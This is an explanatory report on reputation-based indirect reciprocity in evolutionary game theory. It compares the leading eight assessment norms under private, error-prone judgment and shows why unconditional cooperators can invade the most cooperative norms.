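# Cooperation level and robustness to unconditional cooperators in reputation-based indirect reciprocity

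## What is reputation-based cooperation, and what is the trade-off?

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation in which people help those who have helped others. The reward comes from a third party who saw or heard of the help, not from the person who received it. Sigmund (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, sums this up as "You scratch my back, and someone will scratch yours", and admits that it looks more suspect than the ordinary exchange of favours between two people. But the ordinary exchange requires repeated meetings, and people in a large society often deal with strangers they will not see again.

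Reputation is the usual explanation of how indirect reciprocity can work. If helping earns people a good reputation, and people help only those who have one, the help they receive eventually makes up for the help they give. The outcome depends heavily on which acts earn a good reputation. Researchers study this question using evolutionary game theory, which examines how behaviours spread in a population when the more successful ones gain followers or offspring. Among the best-known rules for assigning reputations, those that produce the most cooperation allow people who help everyone unconditionally to spread, while those that prevent this produce less cooperation.

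### The donation game and its rules

Nearly all of the theory uses a very simple interaction called the donation game. Two members of a large population are picked at random, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can cooperate (C), which costs the donor c and gives the recipient a larger benefit b, or defect (D), which gives both nothing. The game repeats indefinitely, with a new random pair each time. If everyone cooperates, each person gains b − c for every two turns, one as donor and one as recipient. If everyone defects, nobody gains anything. In any single game, however, the donor does better by defecting. The ratio b/c is the benefit per unit of cost, and theorists usually state their results as a range of b/c within which cooperation persists.

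In these models, a reputation is either good (G) or bad (B). An *assessment rule* determines whether an observer labels a donor good or bad after seeing the donor act. An *action rule* determines whether a donor helps, given the recipient's reputation and sometimes the donor's own. A *norm* is an assessment rule together with the action rule that goes with it.

Suppose Ana, the donor, helps Ben, the recipient, while Carla and Dev watch. The simplest kind of observer judges Ana only by her act, which theorists call first-order information, and labels her good. An observer who also considers Ben's reputation, to judge whether he deserved help, uses second-order information. Third-order information is Ana's reputation before she acted. An observer might welcome help from someone with a bad reputation as an attempt to make amends, but see the same help from someone with a good reputation differently.

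Now suppose Carla thinks well of Ben but Dev thinks badly of him, perhaps because Dev misread something Ben did earlier. Both think well of Ana. When Ana helps Ben, Carla sees a good person help another good person, while Dev sees a good person help a bad one. The conflict arises over whether Dev should now think well or badly of Ana.

Norm(action, recipient, donor) is the label an observer gives the donor, based on the reputations that the recipient and donor had in that observer's eyes before the act. Carla uses Norm(C,G,G) and Dev uses Norm(C,B,G). This report calls Norm(C,B,G) the *pivotal judgment*. The action rule follows the same order, so Action(B,G) is what a good donor does when meeting a bad recipient.

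Papers differ in which of the two reputations they list first. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, put the recipient first, as here. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, and Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, put the donor first. A reader who misses the switch will confuse a good donor who helps a bad recipient with a bad donor who helps a good one. The second case is uncontroversial among the norms that matter here, so that reader will miss the conflict entirely. Terms also differ between papers, and Peña and colleagues use "norm" only for the assessment rule and call the combination of both rules a "moral system".

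### Errors, and why image scoring fails

The models allow for two kinds of mistakes. An *action error* occurs when a donor does the opposite of what they intended. An *assessment error* occurs when an observer assigns the opposite of the label that the rule prescribes. In Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's model, each donor makes an action error with a fixed probability and notices it, and each observer makes an assessment error with another fixed probability, independently of other observers. They set the rate of action errors at 3 percent in much of their analysis. Some other models count only failures to help as action errors, since it is easier to imagine someone failing to help than helping by accident.

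Even rare mistakes undermine cooperation under the simplest norm, *image scoring*, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied in 1998. Observers label a donor good for helping and bad for refusing, regardless of the recipient's reputation. Donors who follow the norm help good recipients and refuse bad ones. Without errors, a population that starts out good stays good. But if Ana intends to help Ben and fails, observers label her bad. The next donor who meets Ana follows the norm and refuses her, so observers label that donor bad too. A third donor then refuses the second and is also labeled bad, and so on.

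The arithmetic is short. Let h be the share of people with a good name, and let a small fraction ε of intended help fail. A donor helps only if the recipient is good and the attempt succeeds, which has probability (1 − ε)h. Only donors who help come out with a good name, so once everyone has had a turn the share of good people is (1 − ε)h, a little less than before. With ε at 3 percent it goes from 100 percent to 97, then to about 94, and falls below half after 23 turns each. As Sigmund's version of this calculation shows, the only level at which it can settle is zero. (If errors run equally in both directions, so that refusals sometimes turn into help and bad donors sometimes receive good labels, the share settles at one half. People then help about half the time, which is still a poor result for a population in which everyone is trying to cooperate.)

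Scoring that treats all refusals alike damages the reputation of donors who withhold help from a bad person, even though the system depends on such refusals. This is known as the scoring dilemma (Okada, *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity*, 2020). The usual remedy comes from the economist Robert Sugden, who suggested in 1986 that a refusal should count against the donor only if the recipient was in good standing. Observers need second-order information to apply this rule. Sigmund mentions that a tolerant form of scoring can sustain cooperation with only first-order information, by considering two of a person's past acts and forgiving a single refusal.

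### The leading eight

The number of possible norms grows quickly once observers may consider reputations as well as acts. A third-order assessment rule assigns good or bad to each of the eight combinations of two acts, two recipient reputations and two donor reputations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. An action rule specifies an act for each of the four combinations of reputations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 action rules. In 2004, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa checked all 4,096 pairs. They found that only eight of the assessment rules, each with its matching action rule, kept cooperation high and resisted invasion by players who behaved differently, even with errors in carrying out help and in reporting it. These are the *leading eight*, which later papers label L1 to L8.

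In a follow-up, Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006), in *The leading eight*, asked what the eight have in common, and concluded that success depends on being nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving. In the present notation, the common core is four principles that fix five of the eight entries:

- Maintenance of cooperation: Norm(C,G,G) = G. A good donor who helps a good recipient stays good.
- Identification of defectors: Norm(D,G,G) = Norm(D,G,B) = B. Anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad, whatever their earlier reputation.
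- Justified punishment: Norm(D,B,G) = G. A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good.
- Apology and forgiveness: Norm(C,G,B) = G. A bad donor who helps a good recipient becomes good again.

Image scoring meets all of these conditions except justified punishment. The eight also share part of their action rules: both good and bad donors help good recipients, and good donors refuse to help bad ones.

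Three entries remain free, all for a bad recipient: Norm(C,B,G), Norm(C,B,B) and Norm(D,B,B). Each has two options, which gives the 2³ = 8 norms listed in the table. Each of the eight middle columns is one entry of the assessment rule, with its arguments in the order action, recipient, donor. The last column is Action(B,B), the only entry where the action rules differ.

| Norm | C,G,G | C,G,B | C,B,G | C,B,B | D,G,G | D,G,B | D,B,G | D,B,B | Action(B,B) |
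|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (Standing) | G | G | G | G | B | B | G | B | C |
| L2 (Consistent Standing) | G | G | B | G | B | B | G | B | C |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | G | G | G | G | B | B | G | G | D |
| L4 | G | G | G | B | B | B | G | G | D |
| L5 | G | G | B | G | B | B | G | G | D |
| L6 (Stern Judging) | G | G | B | B | B | B | G | G | D |
| L7 (Staying) | G | G | G | B | B | B | G | B | D |
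| L8 (Judging) | G | G | B | B | B | B | G | B | D |

The last column depends on which act, if any, restores a bad donor's good name when the recipient is also bad. Under L1 and L2 only helping restores it, so the donor helps. Under L4 and L6 only refusing restores it, so the donor refuses. Under L3 and L5 either act restores it, so the donor refuses, because helping would lower its payoff. Under L7 and L8 neither act restores it, so the donor refuses and stays bad until it meets a good recipient. Under L3, L4, L5 and L6, a person with a bad name can regain a good one by refusing to help someone else with a bad name. This looks strange as a moral rule, and Sigmund himself finds it odd.

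None of the eight norms judges a donor on first-order information, meaning the act alone. L3 and L6 also use the recipient's reputation, and the other six use both the recipient's and the donor's. The norms split evenly on the pivotal case, in which a good donor helps a bad recipient. Observers approve of the donor under L1, L3, L4 and L7 and disapprove under L2, L5, L6 and L8. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki sort the eight into three types, because the four disapproving norms also disagree with each other about a bad donor who helps a bad recipient.

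### Public and private assessment

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed *public assessment*, in which everyone holds the same opinion of each person. Sigmund describes this as one observer watching each interaction and everyone else adopting that observer's judgment. The observer can still make mistakes, but everyone shares them. If the observer wrongly labels Ben bad, so does everyone else. They all understand why the next donor refuses him, and Ben regains his good reputation the next time he helps a good recipient. Under public assessment, all of the leading eight approach full cooperation as errors become rare.

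Under *private assessment*, each observer forms opinions alone, so observers can disagree about the same person. Describing the population therefore takes a table of who thinks what of whom, called an image matrix, instead of a single list of reputations. For the population of 501 that Fujimoto and Ohtsuki simulated, this table holds about a quarter of a million opinions. They make the problem manageable by tracking each person's *goodness*, the share of the rest of the population that regards the person as good, and whether the person regards himself or herself as good. They track this self-opinion because some action rules depend on it.

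Donors also act on private opinions. In the disagreement about Ben, if Ana shares Dev's low view of him, she refuses to help. Dev considers her refusal justified and continues to think well of her, but Carla, who thinks Ben is good, considers it unjustified and now thinks badly of her. Carla and Dev then disagree about Ana as well as Ben. This happens under all of the leading eight norms because it follows from two principles they share. If Ana helps Ben instead, the result depends on which of the eight norms Carla and Dev follow, because it then depends on how Dev judges her.

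Results for public assessment therefore do not carry over to private assessment. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) found that most of the leading eight norms are no longer stable when opinions are private and people sometimes misperceive what others do. The norms that still evolved in the model could not sustain full cooperation.

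Fujimoto and Ohtsuki assume that every member of the population sees every act, which limits disagreement. Observers in their model disagree only because of assessment errors and the consequences of those errors. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki call full observation highly idealized and suggest that future work should let only a fraction of the population see each act.

### Rare mutants, invasion and stability

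A norm that produces high cooperation when everyone follows it may still not last, because another behaviour may earn a higher payoff. To test for this, theorists imagine a population in which everyone follows one norm and add a few *mutants* who behave differently. The mutants are so rare that they almost never meet each other and don't change the norm followers' average payoff. If the mutants earn more than the norm followers, they spread, or *invade*. A norm is *evolutionarily stable* if every kind of rare mutant earns strictly less than the norm's followers.

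"Every kind" needs some qualification. Glynatsi and colleagues explain that with public assessment, individual mutants cannot change how the population assigns reputations, so it is enough to consider mutants with a different action rule. Sigmund warns that the leading eight are called that because they resist other action rules, which does not imply that they resist people who judge by a different assessment rule.

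For private assessment, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki consider two mutants. Unconditional cooperators (ALLC) always intend to help, and unconditional defectors (ALLD) never do. Observers still judge both mutants, but neither uses reputations, so neither needs an assessment rule. This simplicity is a large part of what makes the calculation possible.

The payoffs are easy to write down if one ignores action errors. Let H be the *cooperation level*, the probability that a donor helps when everyone follows the same norm. A norm follower gives help and receives it equally often, and so earns (b − c)H on average. Let R be the probability that a norm follower helps a given mutant. An ALLC mutant pays the cost every time and earns bR − c. An ALLD mutant never pays and earns bR. Comparing each with the norm followers gives two conditions:

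- ALLC invades when b(R − H) > c(1 − H).
- ALLD invades when b(H − R) < cH.

In the condition for ALLC, the left-hand side is the value of any extra help that unconditional cooperators receive, and the right-hand side is what norm followers save by refusing to help some recipients. If observers think no better of unconditional cooperators than of norm followers, ALLC attracts no extra help and cannot invade at any b/c, so long as norm followers sometimes refuse. If observers do think better of unconditional cooperators, a large enough benefit makes the extra help worth more than the forgone savings. Defectors (ALLD) save every cost but receive less help, so they do better than norm followers only when the benefit is small.

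A norm therefore tends to have a lower and an upper limit on b/c. ALLD invades below the lower limit, and ALLC invades above the upper limit. The values between them are the *stability range*. Stability in this range is weaker than full evolutionary stability because it covers only these two mutants. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki leave other mutants to later work.

### The trade-off

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki calculated the cooperation level and stability range of each of the leading eight norms under private, error-prone assessment. Under L1, L3, L4 and L7, observers approve of a good donor who helps a bad recipient. Cooperation is close to its maximum under these norms when assessment errors are rare, but ALLC can invade once b/c exceeds a comparatively low threshold. Under L2 and L5, observers disapprove of such help. ALLC then invades less easily and the stability range is wider, but norm followers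 cooperate less with one another. The analysis covers only eight of a much larger number of norms, and only rare ALLC and ALLD mutants.

Disapproving of the pivotal act is not enough to secure the wider range. Observers who follow L6 or L8 also disapprove of it, but under those two norms cooperation among norm followers is low and ALLD invades easily. The trade-off therefore excludes L6 and L8 and is between L1, L3, L4 and L7 on one side and L2 and L5 on the other.

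People who help everyone can threaten cooperation because they reward defectors whom norm followers would refuse to help.

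## Which norms produce the most cooperation when people judge privately?

When everyone follows the same norm, donors help the people they think well of. Cooperation is incomplete because some opinions are mistaken and lead to more mistaken opinions. How much cooperation a norm produces depends largely on whether mistakes spread or die out.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, illustrate the problem with three people, here called Ana, Ben and Dev, who all think well of one another. Ben helps Ana, but Dev misjudges the act and labels Ben bad. Dev later has a chance to help Ben and refuses, as the norm requires. Ana and Ben both think Ben is good, so they label Dev bad for refusing to help a good person. Dev's one mistake has led to two more bad opinions, even though Ana and Ben applied the norm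 correctly.

That sequence can occur under any of the leading eight norms. The norms differ in what happens to Dev's mistake when someone helps Ben.

### One update, step by step

Researchers usually study private opinions by simulating the whole image matrix. In *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022) simplified this for second-order norms by tracking only how many people have each level of goodness. Their later analysis of the leading eight adds each person's opinion of themselves, called *self-reputation*, which affects behaviour only under L1 and L2.

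Suppose Ana is the donor, Ben is the recipient, and both have a goodness of 0.9. Donors make action errors 3 percent of the time and observers make assessment errors 10 percent of the time. One round then goes as follows:

1. Ana consults her own opinion of Ben. Since 90 percent of the population thinks well of him, the chance that she does is 0.9. If so, she intends to help. If not, she intends to refuse (unless the norm is L1 or L2 and she also thinks badly of herself).
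2. An action error may reverse her intention. She actually helps with probability 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.876.
3. Ana judges her own act by the assessment rule and updates her self-reputation.
4. Every other member of the population judges the same act, using his or her own earlier opinions of Ben and Ana. Of these observers, 81 percent think well of both, 9 percent only of Ben, 9 percent only of Ana, and 1 percent of neither.
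5. Each observer independently has a 10 percent chance of assigning the wrong label.

Ana's new goodness is the share of observers who end up labeling her good. In general, let r be the recipient's goodness and d the donor's goodness before the act. Let n(A,X,Y) be the probability that an observer labels the donor good after act A, when the observer thinks X of the recipient and Y of the donor. This is 0.9 where the rule prescribes good and 0.1 where it prescribes bad. The donor's expected goodness after the act is

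r·d·n(A,G,G) + r(1 − d)·n(A,G,B) + (1 − r)d·n(A,B,G) + (1 − r)(1 − d)·n(A,B,B).

If Ana helps Ben, her expected goodness is 0.90 under L3, about 0.83 under L5 and 0.82 under L6. If she refuses, it is 0.18 under all three. The small differences after helping matter because Ana will be a recipient in later rounds, and under L5 and L6 her lower goodness will then reduce the expected goodness of those who help her.

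Chance moves the actual figure slightly above or below the expected one. In a population of 501, the typical deviation is only about 1.3 percentage points. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki approximate the distribution of these deviations with a bell curve.

The population reaches equilibrium when further updates no longer change the distribution of goodness and self-reputation. No general formula gives this distribution, so Fujimoto and Ohtsuki find it numerically. They start with people spread evenly over all levels of goodness, apply the update repeatedly, and stop when the distribution barely changes. They then compare the result with simulations of 501 individuals, using the same error rates as in the example and averaging over 2,000 points in time. The two match almost perfectly for all eight norms. The formula multiplies r by d, which treats an observer's opinions of the donor and the recipient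 as unrelated, and the match suggests that this assumption introduces little error. The numerical method also needs much less computation, because the amount does not depend on the size of the population, while the computation needed for simulation grows with the square of it.

### Three reputation structures

The eight distributions fall into the three types that the last section mentioned.

Under the Type 1 norms (L1, L3, L4 and L7), most people have a goodness close to 0.9, which is about the maximum because one observer in ten mislabels even a faultless act. A much smaller group has very low goodness, and a few people lie in between.

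For L3, the 2022 paper gives an exact formula that shows who these people are. At the error rates above, about 78 percent of the population helped someone in their last turn as donor and have a goodness of 0.9. About 10 percent have a goodness of 0.18 because they last refused someone whom most others think well of, either by accident or because they held an unusually low opinion of that person. Another 8 percent have a goodness of about 0.76 because they last refused someone from the 0.18 group, and most observers thought the refusal was justified. A bad reputation rarely lasts long under L3, because observers judge only the latest act and a donor's next act will probably be to help someone.

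The Type 2 norms (L2 and L5) produce a broad, continuous distribution of goodness, with the highest peak near 0.8, a second peak at low goodness, and many people at intermediate levels.

The Type 3 norms (L6 and L8) produce a single peak, at 0.5 under L6 and lower under L8. Under L6, almost everyone is considered good by about half the population and bad by the other half. The average reputation is much lower than under L3, but no one has as poor a reputation as the unlucky 10 percent under L3.

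People with higher goodness have higher self-reputations under all eight norms, meaning they more often think well of themselves. Self-reputations are lower under L7 and L8 than under the other six because, under those two norms, a bad donor cannot earn a good label by meeting a bad recipient.

Cooperation levels follow from these distributions. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki keep action errors at 3 percent and let assessment errors become rare. They report that cooperation then approaches 0.97 under Type 1 and about 0.8 under Type 2, and never exceeds 0.5 under Type 3. The 0.97 figure seems slightly too high. It is the share of intended help that succeeds, but donors also refuse the roughly 3 percent of people who recently failed to help by accident, so the exact formula for L3 gives about 0.94. The ranking of the types is the same either way.

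Without action errors, cooperation under Type 1 is about 1 − 2e, where e is a small rate of assessment error. Half of the loss comes from observers who mislabel a donor directly, and half from people who lost their good name by acting on such a mislabel. With 1 percent assessment errors, cooperation is about 98 percent. Cooperation is close to the maximum only when errors are rare. With 10 percent assessment errors and the usual 3 percent action errors, cooperation under L3 is only about 78 percent.

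### How disagreement passes from one person to the next

In the earlier example, Carla thinks well of Ben and Dev thinks badly of him. Both think well of Ana, and Ana helps Ben. Carla labels Ana good under any of the eight norms. Dev sees a good person help a bad one, so his label for Ana is the pivotal judgment, Norm(C,B,G).

Under Type 1 this entry is good, so Carla and Dev agree about Ana even though they still disagree about Ben. Under Types 2 and 3 it is bad, so Carla and Dev disagree about Ana as well. When another well-regarded donor helps Ana, they will disagree about that donor too.

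The same reasoning applies to the other cases. In the table, two observers initially agree about the donor but disagree about the recipient, and they make no new errors. Each cell gives their opinions of the donor after the act.

| Norm | Good donor helps | Bad donor helps | Good donor refuses | Bad donor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (Type 1) | both good | both good | disagree | both bad |
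| L3 (Type 1) | both good | both good | disagree | disagree |
| L4 (Type 1) | both good | disagree | disagree | disagree |
| L7 (Type 1) | both good | disagree | disagree | both bad |
| L2 (Type 2) | disagree | both good | disagree | both bad |
| L5 (Type 2) | disagree | both good | disagree | disagree |
| L6 (Type 3) | disagree | disagree | disagree | disagree |
| L8 (Type 3) | disagree | disagree | disagree | both bad |

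In a cooperative population, most donors have good reputations and most donors help, so the first column of outcomes matters most. Under L4 and L7, disagreement also spreads when a bad donor helps, but this lowers cooperation only slightly because few donors are bad.

The first column has such a large effect because it determines whether errors accumulate. Suppose that 1 percent of observers mislabel any given act, and that everyone otherwise thinks well of everyone. Ana helps Ben, of whom 1 percent of observers think badly. Under Type 1, only the 1 percent who mislabel her act then think badly of Ana, whatever they thought of Ben, and the share stays at 1 percent for each later helper. Under Types 2 and 3, those who thought badly of Ben now think badly of Ana too, which brings the total to about 2 percent. If someone then helps Ana, about 3 percent think badly of that person, and so on.

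Under all eight norms, observers disagree about a good donor who refuses to help, but under Type 1 the damage is limited. If Ana refuses Ben because she is among the few who think badly of him, nearly everyone labels her bad. This is unfair to Ana, but observers mostly agree about her. The next donor will probably refuse her, and most observers will consider this justified, so the disagreement usually spreads no further.

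Lee, Murase and Baek (2021), in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. In their model, opinions and help can take any value between 0 and 1. They started with everyone having a perfect reputation, lowered some opinions slightly, and examined whether these reductions would shrink or grow.

Suppose people's doubts about Ben have an average size of ε. Donors then help Ben a little less, which lowers their own reputations by about ε under all of the leading eight. Under L2, L5, L6 and L8, observers also mark donors down for helping someone they have doubts about, which lowers the donors' reputations by about another ε. Each unit of doubt therefore produces two, and doubts grow. Under L1, L3, L4 and L7, each unit produces only one. To a first approximation, doubts under these norms neither grow nor shrink,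 and smaller effects decide the outcome. In a simulation, a population of 50 people using L3 recovered slowly.

This support is useful because the model is so different, but the evidence is incomplete. Lee and colleagues derived their general condition from the pattern they found in populations of two to five people, and conjectured that it holds for larger ones. The norm that failed to recover in their simulation was one they constructed for the purpose, not one of the leading eight. However, they point out that earlier simulations with ordinary good and bad labels showed slow recovery from a single disagreement under the same four norms.

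In their study of second-order norms, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attributed L3's success to its simplicity, concluding that "moderate simplicity is a key to success". Their later results for the leading eight suggest that this explanation is too broad. L1, L4 and L7 also require observers to consider the donor's previous reputation, yet they do about as well as L3 when errors are rare. L6 uses the same information as L3 but does far worse. Unlike L6, L3 shares the approving pivotal judgment with L1, L4 and L7.

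### Why the spread stops under Type 2

L2 and L5 do much better than L6 and L8, even though all four make the same pivotal judgment. The difference comes from Norm(C,B,B), the label for a bad donor who helps a bad recipient.

Suppose Dev has labeled Ana bad for helping Ben. Ana then helps Eve, whom Dev also considers bad. Under L2 and L5, Dev now labels Ana good. Ana can therefore regain a good label from Dev under these two norms by helping anyone, since all eight norms assign a good label to a bad donor who helps a good recipient. Under L6 and L8, she stays bad in Dev's eyes because he considers helping Eve as wrong as helping Ben.

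The update formula shows how strong this effect is. Leaving out new assessment errors, a donor who helps ends up with a goodness of

- 1 under L1 and L3,
- 1 − (1 − r)(1 − d) under L4 and L7,
- 1 − (1 − r)d under L2 and L5,
- r under L6 and L8.

Under L6 and L8, a donor who helps ends up with the recipient's goodness. Under L2 and L5, the only observers who judge the donor as bad for helping are those who think badly of the recipient and well of the donor. When both parties have a goodness of 0.9, the results are almost the same, with the donor ending up at 0.91 under L2 and L5 and at 0.90 under L6 and L8. When both are at 0.5, the donor ends up at 0.75 under L2 and L5 and at 0.5 under L6 and L8. A donor at 0.2 who helps a recipient at 0.5 rises to 0.9 under L2 and L5, but only to 0.5 under L6 and L8.

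So this kind of forgiveness does little to stop the decline from starting, because at first most donors are good and the pivotal judgment applies. Its effect grows as reputations worsen and more observers think badly of the donor. This fits Type 2's place between the other two types, with cooperation well below the Type 1 level but far from collapse.

### The collapse of Stern Judging

Under L6, or Stern Judging, observers who disagree about the recipient also disagree about the donor in all four cases in the table. Its poor performance under private assessment was unsurprising by 2023, because Uchida and Sasaki had already proved in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* (2013) that people who use this norm end up thinking well of one another half the time, at random.

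A simplified version of the argument needs only one quantity. Let m be the probability that two observers disagree about a randomly chosen person. Under L6, two observers who agree about a recipient also agree about the donor, and two who disagree about the recipient disagree about the donor, unless exactly one of them makes an assessment error. If the error rate is e, the chance that exactly one errs is δ = 2e(1 − e). After everyone has acted once more, the probability of disagreement is

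m(1 − δ) + (1 − m)δ.

This exceeds m whenever m is below one half, so disagreement keeps rising until m reaches one half, where two people's opinions match no more often than chance. Uchida and Sasaki's more general proof also covers populations in which only a fraction of members see each act. They found that goodness settles at one half if there are any assessment errors or if anyone misses any acts.

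When assessment is public, everyone sees everything, and no one makes assessment errors, the share of good people under L6 is 1/(1 + ε), where ε is the chance that intended help fails. If ε is 3 percent, about 97 percent of people are good. Private assessment errors, however rare, eventually bring this share down to 50 percent.

Uchida and Sasaki also simulated the decline in a population of 100. Everyone began with a good reputation, each person saw 99 percent of acts, and observers mislabeled 1 percent of what they saw. After 50 acts, some people had bad reputations, but observers still mostly agreed on which people these were. After 5,000 acts, or about 50 per person, the image matrix had no visible order.

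Rarer errors slow the collapse but do not prevent it. The 2022 formulas imply that, for small e, average goodness under L6 closes about 4e of its remaining distance to one half each time everyone acts once. If all acts are visible and 1 percent of labels are wrong, that distance halves about every 17 turns per person. A short-lived population could therefore cooperate quite well under L6 for some time. The equilibrium figures describe populations that interact long enough for their starting reputations not to matter.

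Fujimoto and Ohtsuki confirmed that people's goodness under L6 averages one half and also found its full distribution. Goodness varies exactly as much as it would if every observer tossed a coin to judge each person, and neither error rate affects the result.

### Recovery from complete disorder

Low cooperation under L8 has a related cause. Le and Baek (2025), in *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness*, considered a population in which every opinion is equally likely to be good or bad, and calculated the average goodness after everyone acts and judges once without new errors. For L3 to L8, this equals the number of Gs in the norm's assessment rule divided by eight, because all eight combinations of act and reputations are equally likely. The result is 6/8 under L3, 5/8 under L4 and L5, 4/8 under L6 and L7, and 3/8 under L8. Under L1 and L2, where donors help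 more often, it is 13/16 and 5/8, respectively.

A population in complete disorder therefore begins to recover under L1 to L5, does not change under L6, and gets worse under L8. Under L8, a bad donor who meets a bad recipient can do nothing to regain a good reputation, and this happens more often when more people are bad.

Le and Baek then gave each person a different rate of assessment error, drawn evenly from zero to one half. They predicted that opinions under L7 would average one half, as under L6, and their simulations of 100 people matched this prediction. The result is less expected for L7, which belongs to the most cooperative type. But the average error rate was 25 percent, far above the 10 percent at which Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found the sharp peak near 0.9, so the two results are compatible. L7 probably loses its advantage sooner than L1 or L3 as observers become less reliable,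 because observers under L7 approve when a good donor helps a bad recipient but not when a bad donor does, and in a population with many errors a large share of donors are bad.

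## Why can unconditional cooperators invade the most cooperative norms?

Under Type 1 norms, people who help everyone (ALLC) keep a slightly better reputation than people who follow the norm. Norm followers refuse to help anyone they think badly of, and sometimes nobody else shares that low opinion, so nearly everyone condemns the refusal. ALLC players avoid this risk because they never intend to refuse anyone. Type 1 observers also approve when a good donor helps a bad recipient, so the only disadvantage of helping indiscriminately is the cost of the extra help. If help is valuable enough, the better reputation outweighs that cost.

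### The payoff comparison

With H as the cooperation level among norm followers and R as the probability that a norm follower helps the mutant, the earlier condition for ALLC to invade, which ignores action errors, was

b(R − H) > c(1 − H).

If a fraction *a* of all actions go wrong, ALLC helps with probability 1 − *a*, and the right-hand side becomes c(1 − *a* − H). If R > H, ALLC can therefore invade when b/c exceeds (1 − *a* − H)/(R − H).

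R depends on what norm followers think of the mutant. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki show that a mutant's average goodness depends on the norm followers' average goodness but not on how goodness varies among them. Once the norm followers' average is known, a single linear equation gives the average goodness of an ALLC or ALLD mutant.

### Deriving the limits for Type 1

Suppose there are no action errors and observers mislabel a small fraction e of acts, so that terms in e² are negligible. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki find the norm followers' goodness by starting everyone's goodness at its maximum, about 1 − e, and updating it until it stops changing.

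In the first update under L3, a fraction e of donors refuse to help a recipient whom nearly everyone else thinks well of, and these donors' goodness falls to 2e. The remaining 2e comes from a fraction e of observers who share the donor's low opinion of the recipient and another fraction e who mislabel the refusal.

In the second update, a fraction e of recipients have this very low goodness. Donors refuse them and most observers approve, which leaves those donors with a goodness of 1 − 3e. A third update changes nothing except terms in e². The population then consists of a fraction 1 − 2e with goodness 1 − e, a fraction e with goodness 1 − 3e, and a fraction e with goodness 2e. The average is

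(1 − 2e)(1 − e) + e(1 − 3e) + e(2e) ≈ 1 − 2e.

The groups differ slightly under L1, L4 and L7, but the average is the same. The cooperation level is therefore also 1 − 2e, the figure given in the last section. (Under L1, donors who think badly of themselves help bad recipients too, but this is rare enough to ignore.)

ALLC helps every time. Under L1 and L3, observers approve of all help, so ALLC's goodness is 1 − e. Under L4 and L7, observers disapprove when a bad donor helps a bad recipient, but an observer rarely thinks badly of both an ALLC donor and the recipient, so the result is again 1 − e. The average payoffs for one turn as donor and one as recipient are therefore:

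- Norm followers: (1 − 2e)(b − c)
- ALLC: (1 − e)b − c

Unconditional cooperators (ALLC) earn e(b − 2c) more than norm followers, so they do better when b/c is above 2 and worse when it is below 2.

The lower limit comes from a similar comparison with unconditional defectors (ALLD). Under L1 and L7, observers label ALLD good only by mistake, with probability about e. Under L3 and L4, the probability is about 3e, because observers also approve when ALLD refuses to help a recipient they consider bad, and they consider a fraction 2e of recipients bad. Norm followers help ALLD with probability e under L7, 2e under L1, and 3e under L3 and L4. ALLD pays no costs, so it earns at most 3eb.

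Norm followers earn (1 − 2e)(b − c), which is more than unconditional defectors (ALLD) earn unless b is very close to c. Under L3, for example, norm followers do better once b/c exceeds about 1 + 3e. As assessment errors become rare, the stability range of all four Type 1 norms therefore approaches 1 < b/c < 2.

### A numerical example

Let c = 1 and e = 0.01, so observers mislabel 1% of acts. The payoffs under L3 are then as follows.

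| Benefit b | Norm followers | ALLC | ALLD | Highest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.031 | ALLD |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.485 | 0.045 | Norm followers |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.06 | Tie |
| 3 | 1.96 | 1.97 | 0.09 | ALLC |
| 10 | 8.82 | 8.90 | 0.30 | ALLC |

At b = 3, ALLC earns only about half a percent more than norm followers, so it would probably spread slowly. The difference is e(b − 2c), so rarer errors make the advantage smaller. They do not change the limit of b = 2c, because the extra help that ALLC receives and the extra help that it gives are both proportional to e. Without errors, ALLC and norm followers would earn the same, because norm followers would never have a reason to refuse anyone.

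### Why the limit is two

Norm followers lose 2e of their goodness, and half of that loss comes from acting on their own mislabels. ALLC players cooperate regardless of labels, so they lose only e.

Suppose Dev follows the norm and takes 100 turns as a donor, with e = 0.01. On average, he meets two people he thinks badly of and refuses both. Nearly everyone else also thinks badly of one of them, so observers approve of that refusal. The other is someone nearly everyone thinks well of, but Dev misjudged that person's last act. When he refuses to help them, nearly everyone labels him bad.

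Dev's bad reputation lasts until his next turn as a donor, when he will probably help someone and regain his good one. People are recipients as often as they are donors, so on average Dev misses one act of help in the meantime. By refusing twice, he has saved 2c and lost about b.

Now suppose Finn, an unconditional cooperator, meets the same two people. He helps both, which costs him 2c. Helping the person whom most others think well of keeps his good reputation, which is worth b. Helping the person whom nearly everyone thinks badly of doesn't change his reputation. Most observers see this as the pivotal case, Norm(C,B,G), and under Type 1 they label Finn good, as they would have if he had refused. So Finn does better than Dev if b is more than 2c.

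Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, reached the same limits for L3 in a different way. They considered which action rule would earn a mutant the most if the mutant judged others by the same assessment rule as everyone else. A donor's future payoff depends on how observers will judge the act, which depends on what they think of the recipient. The donor's own opinion of the recipient is useful only as a clue to the observers' opinions.

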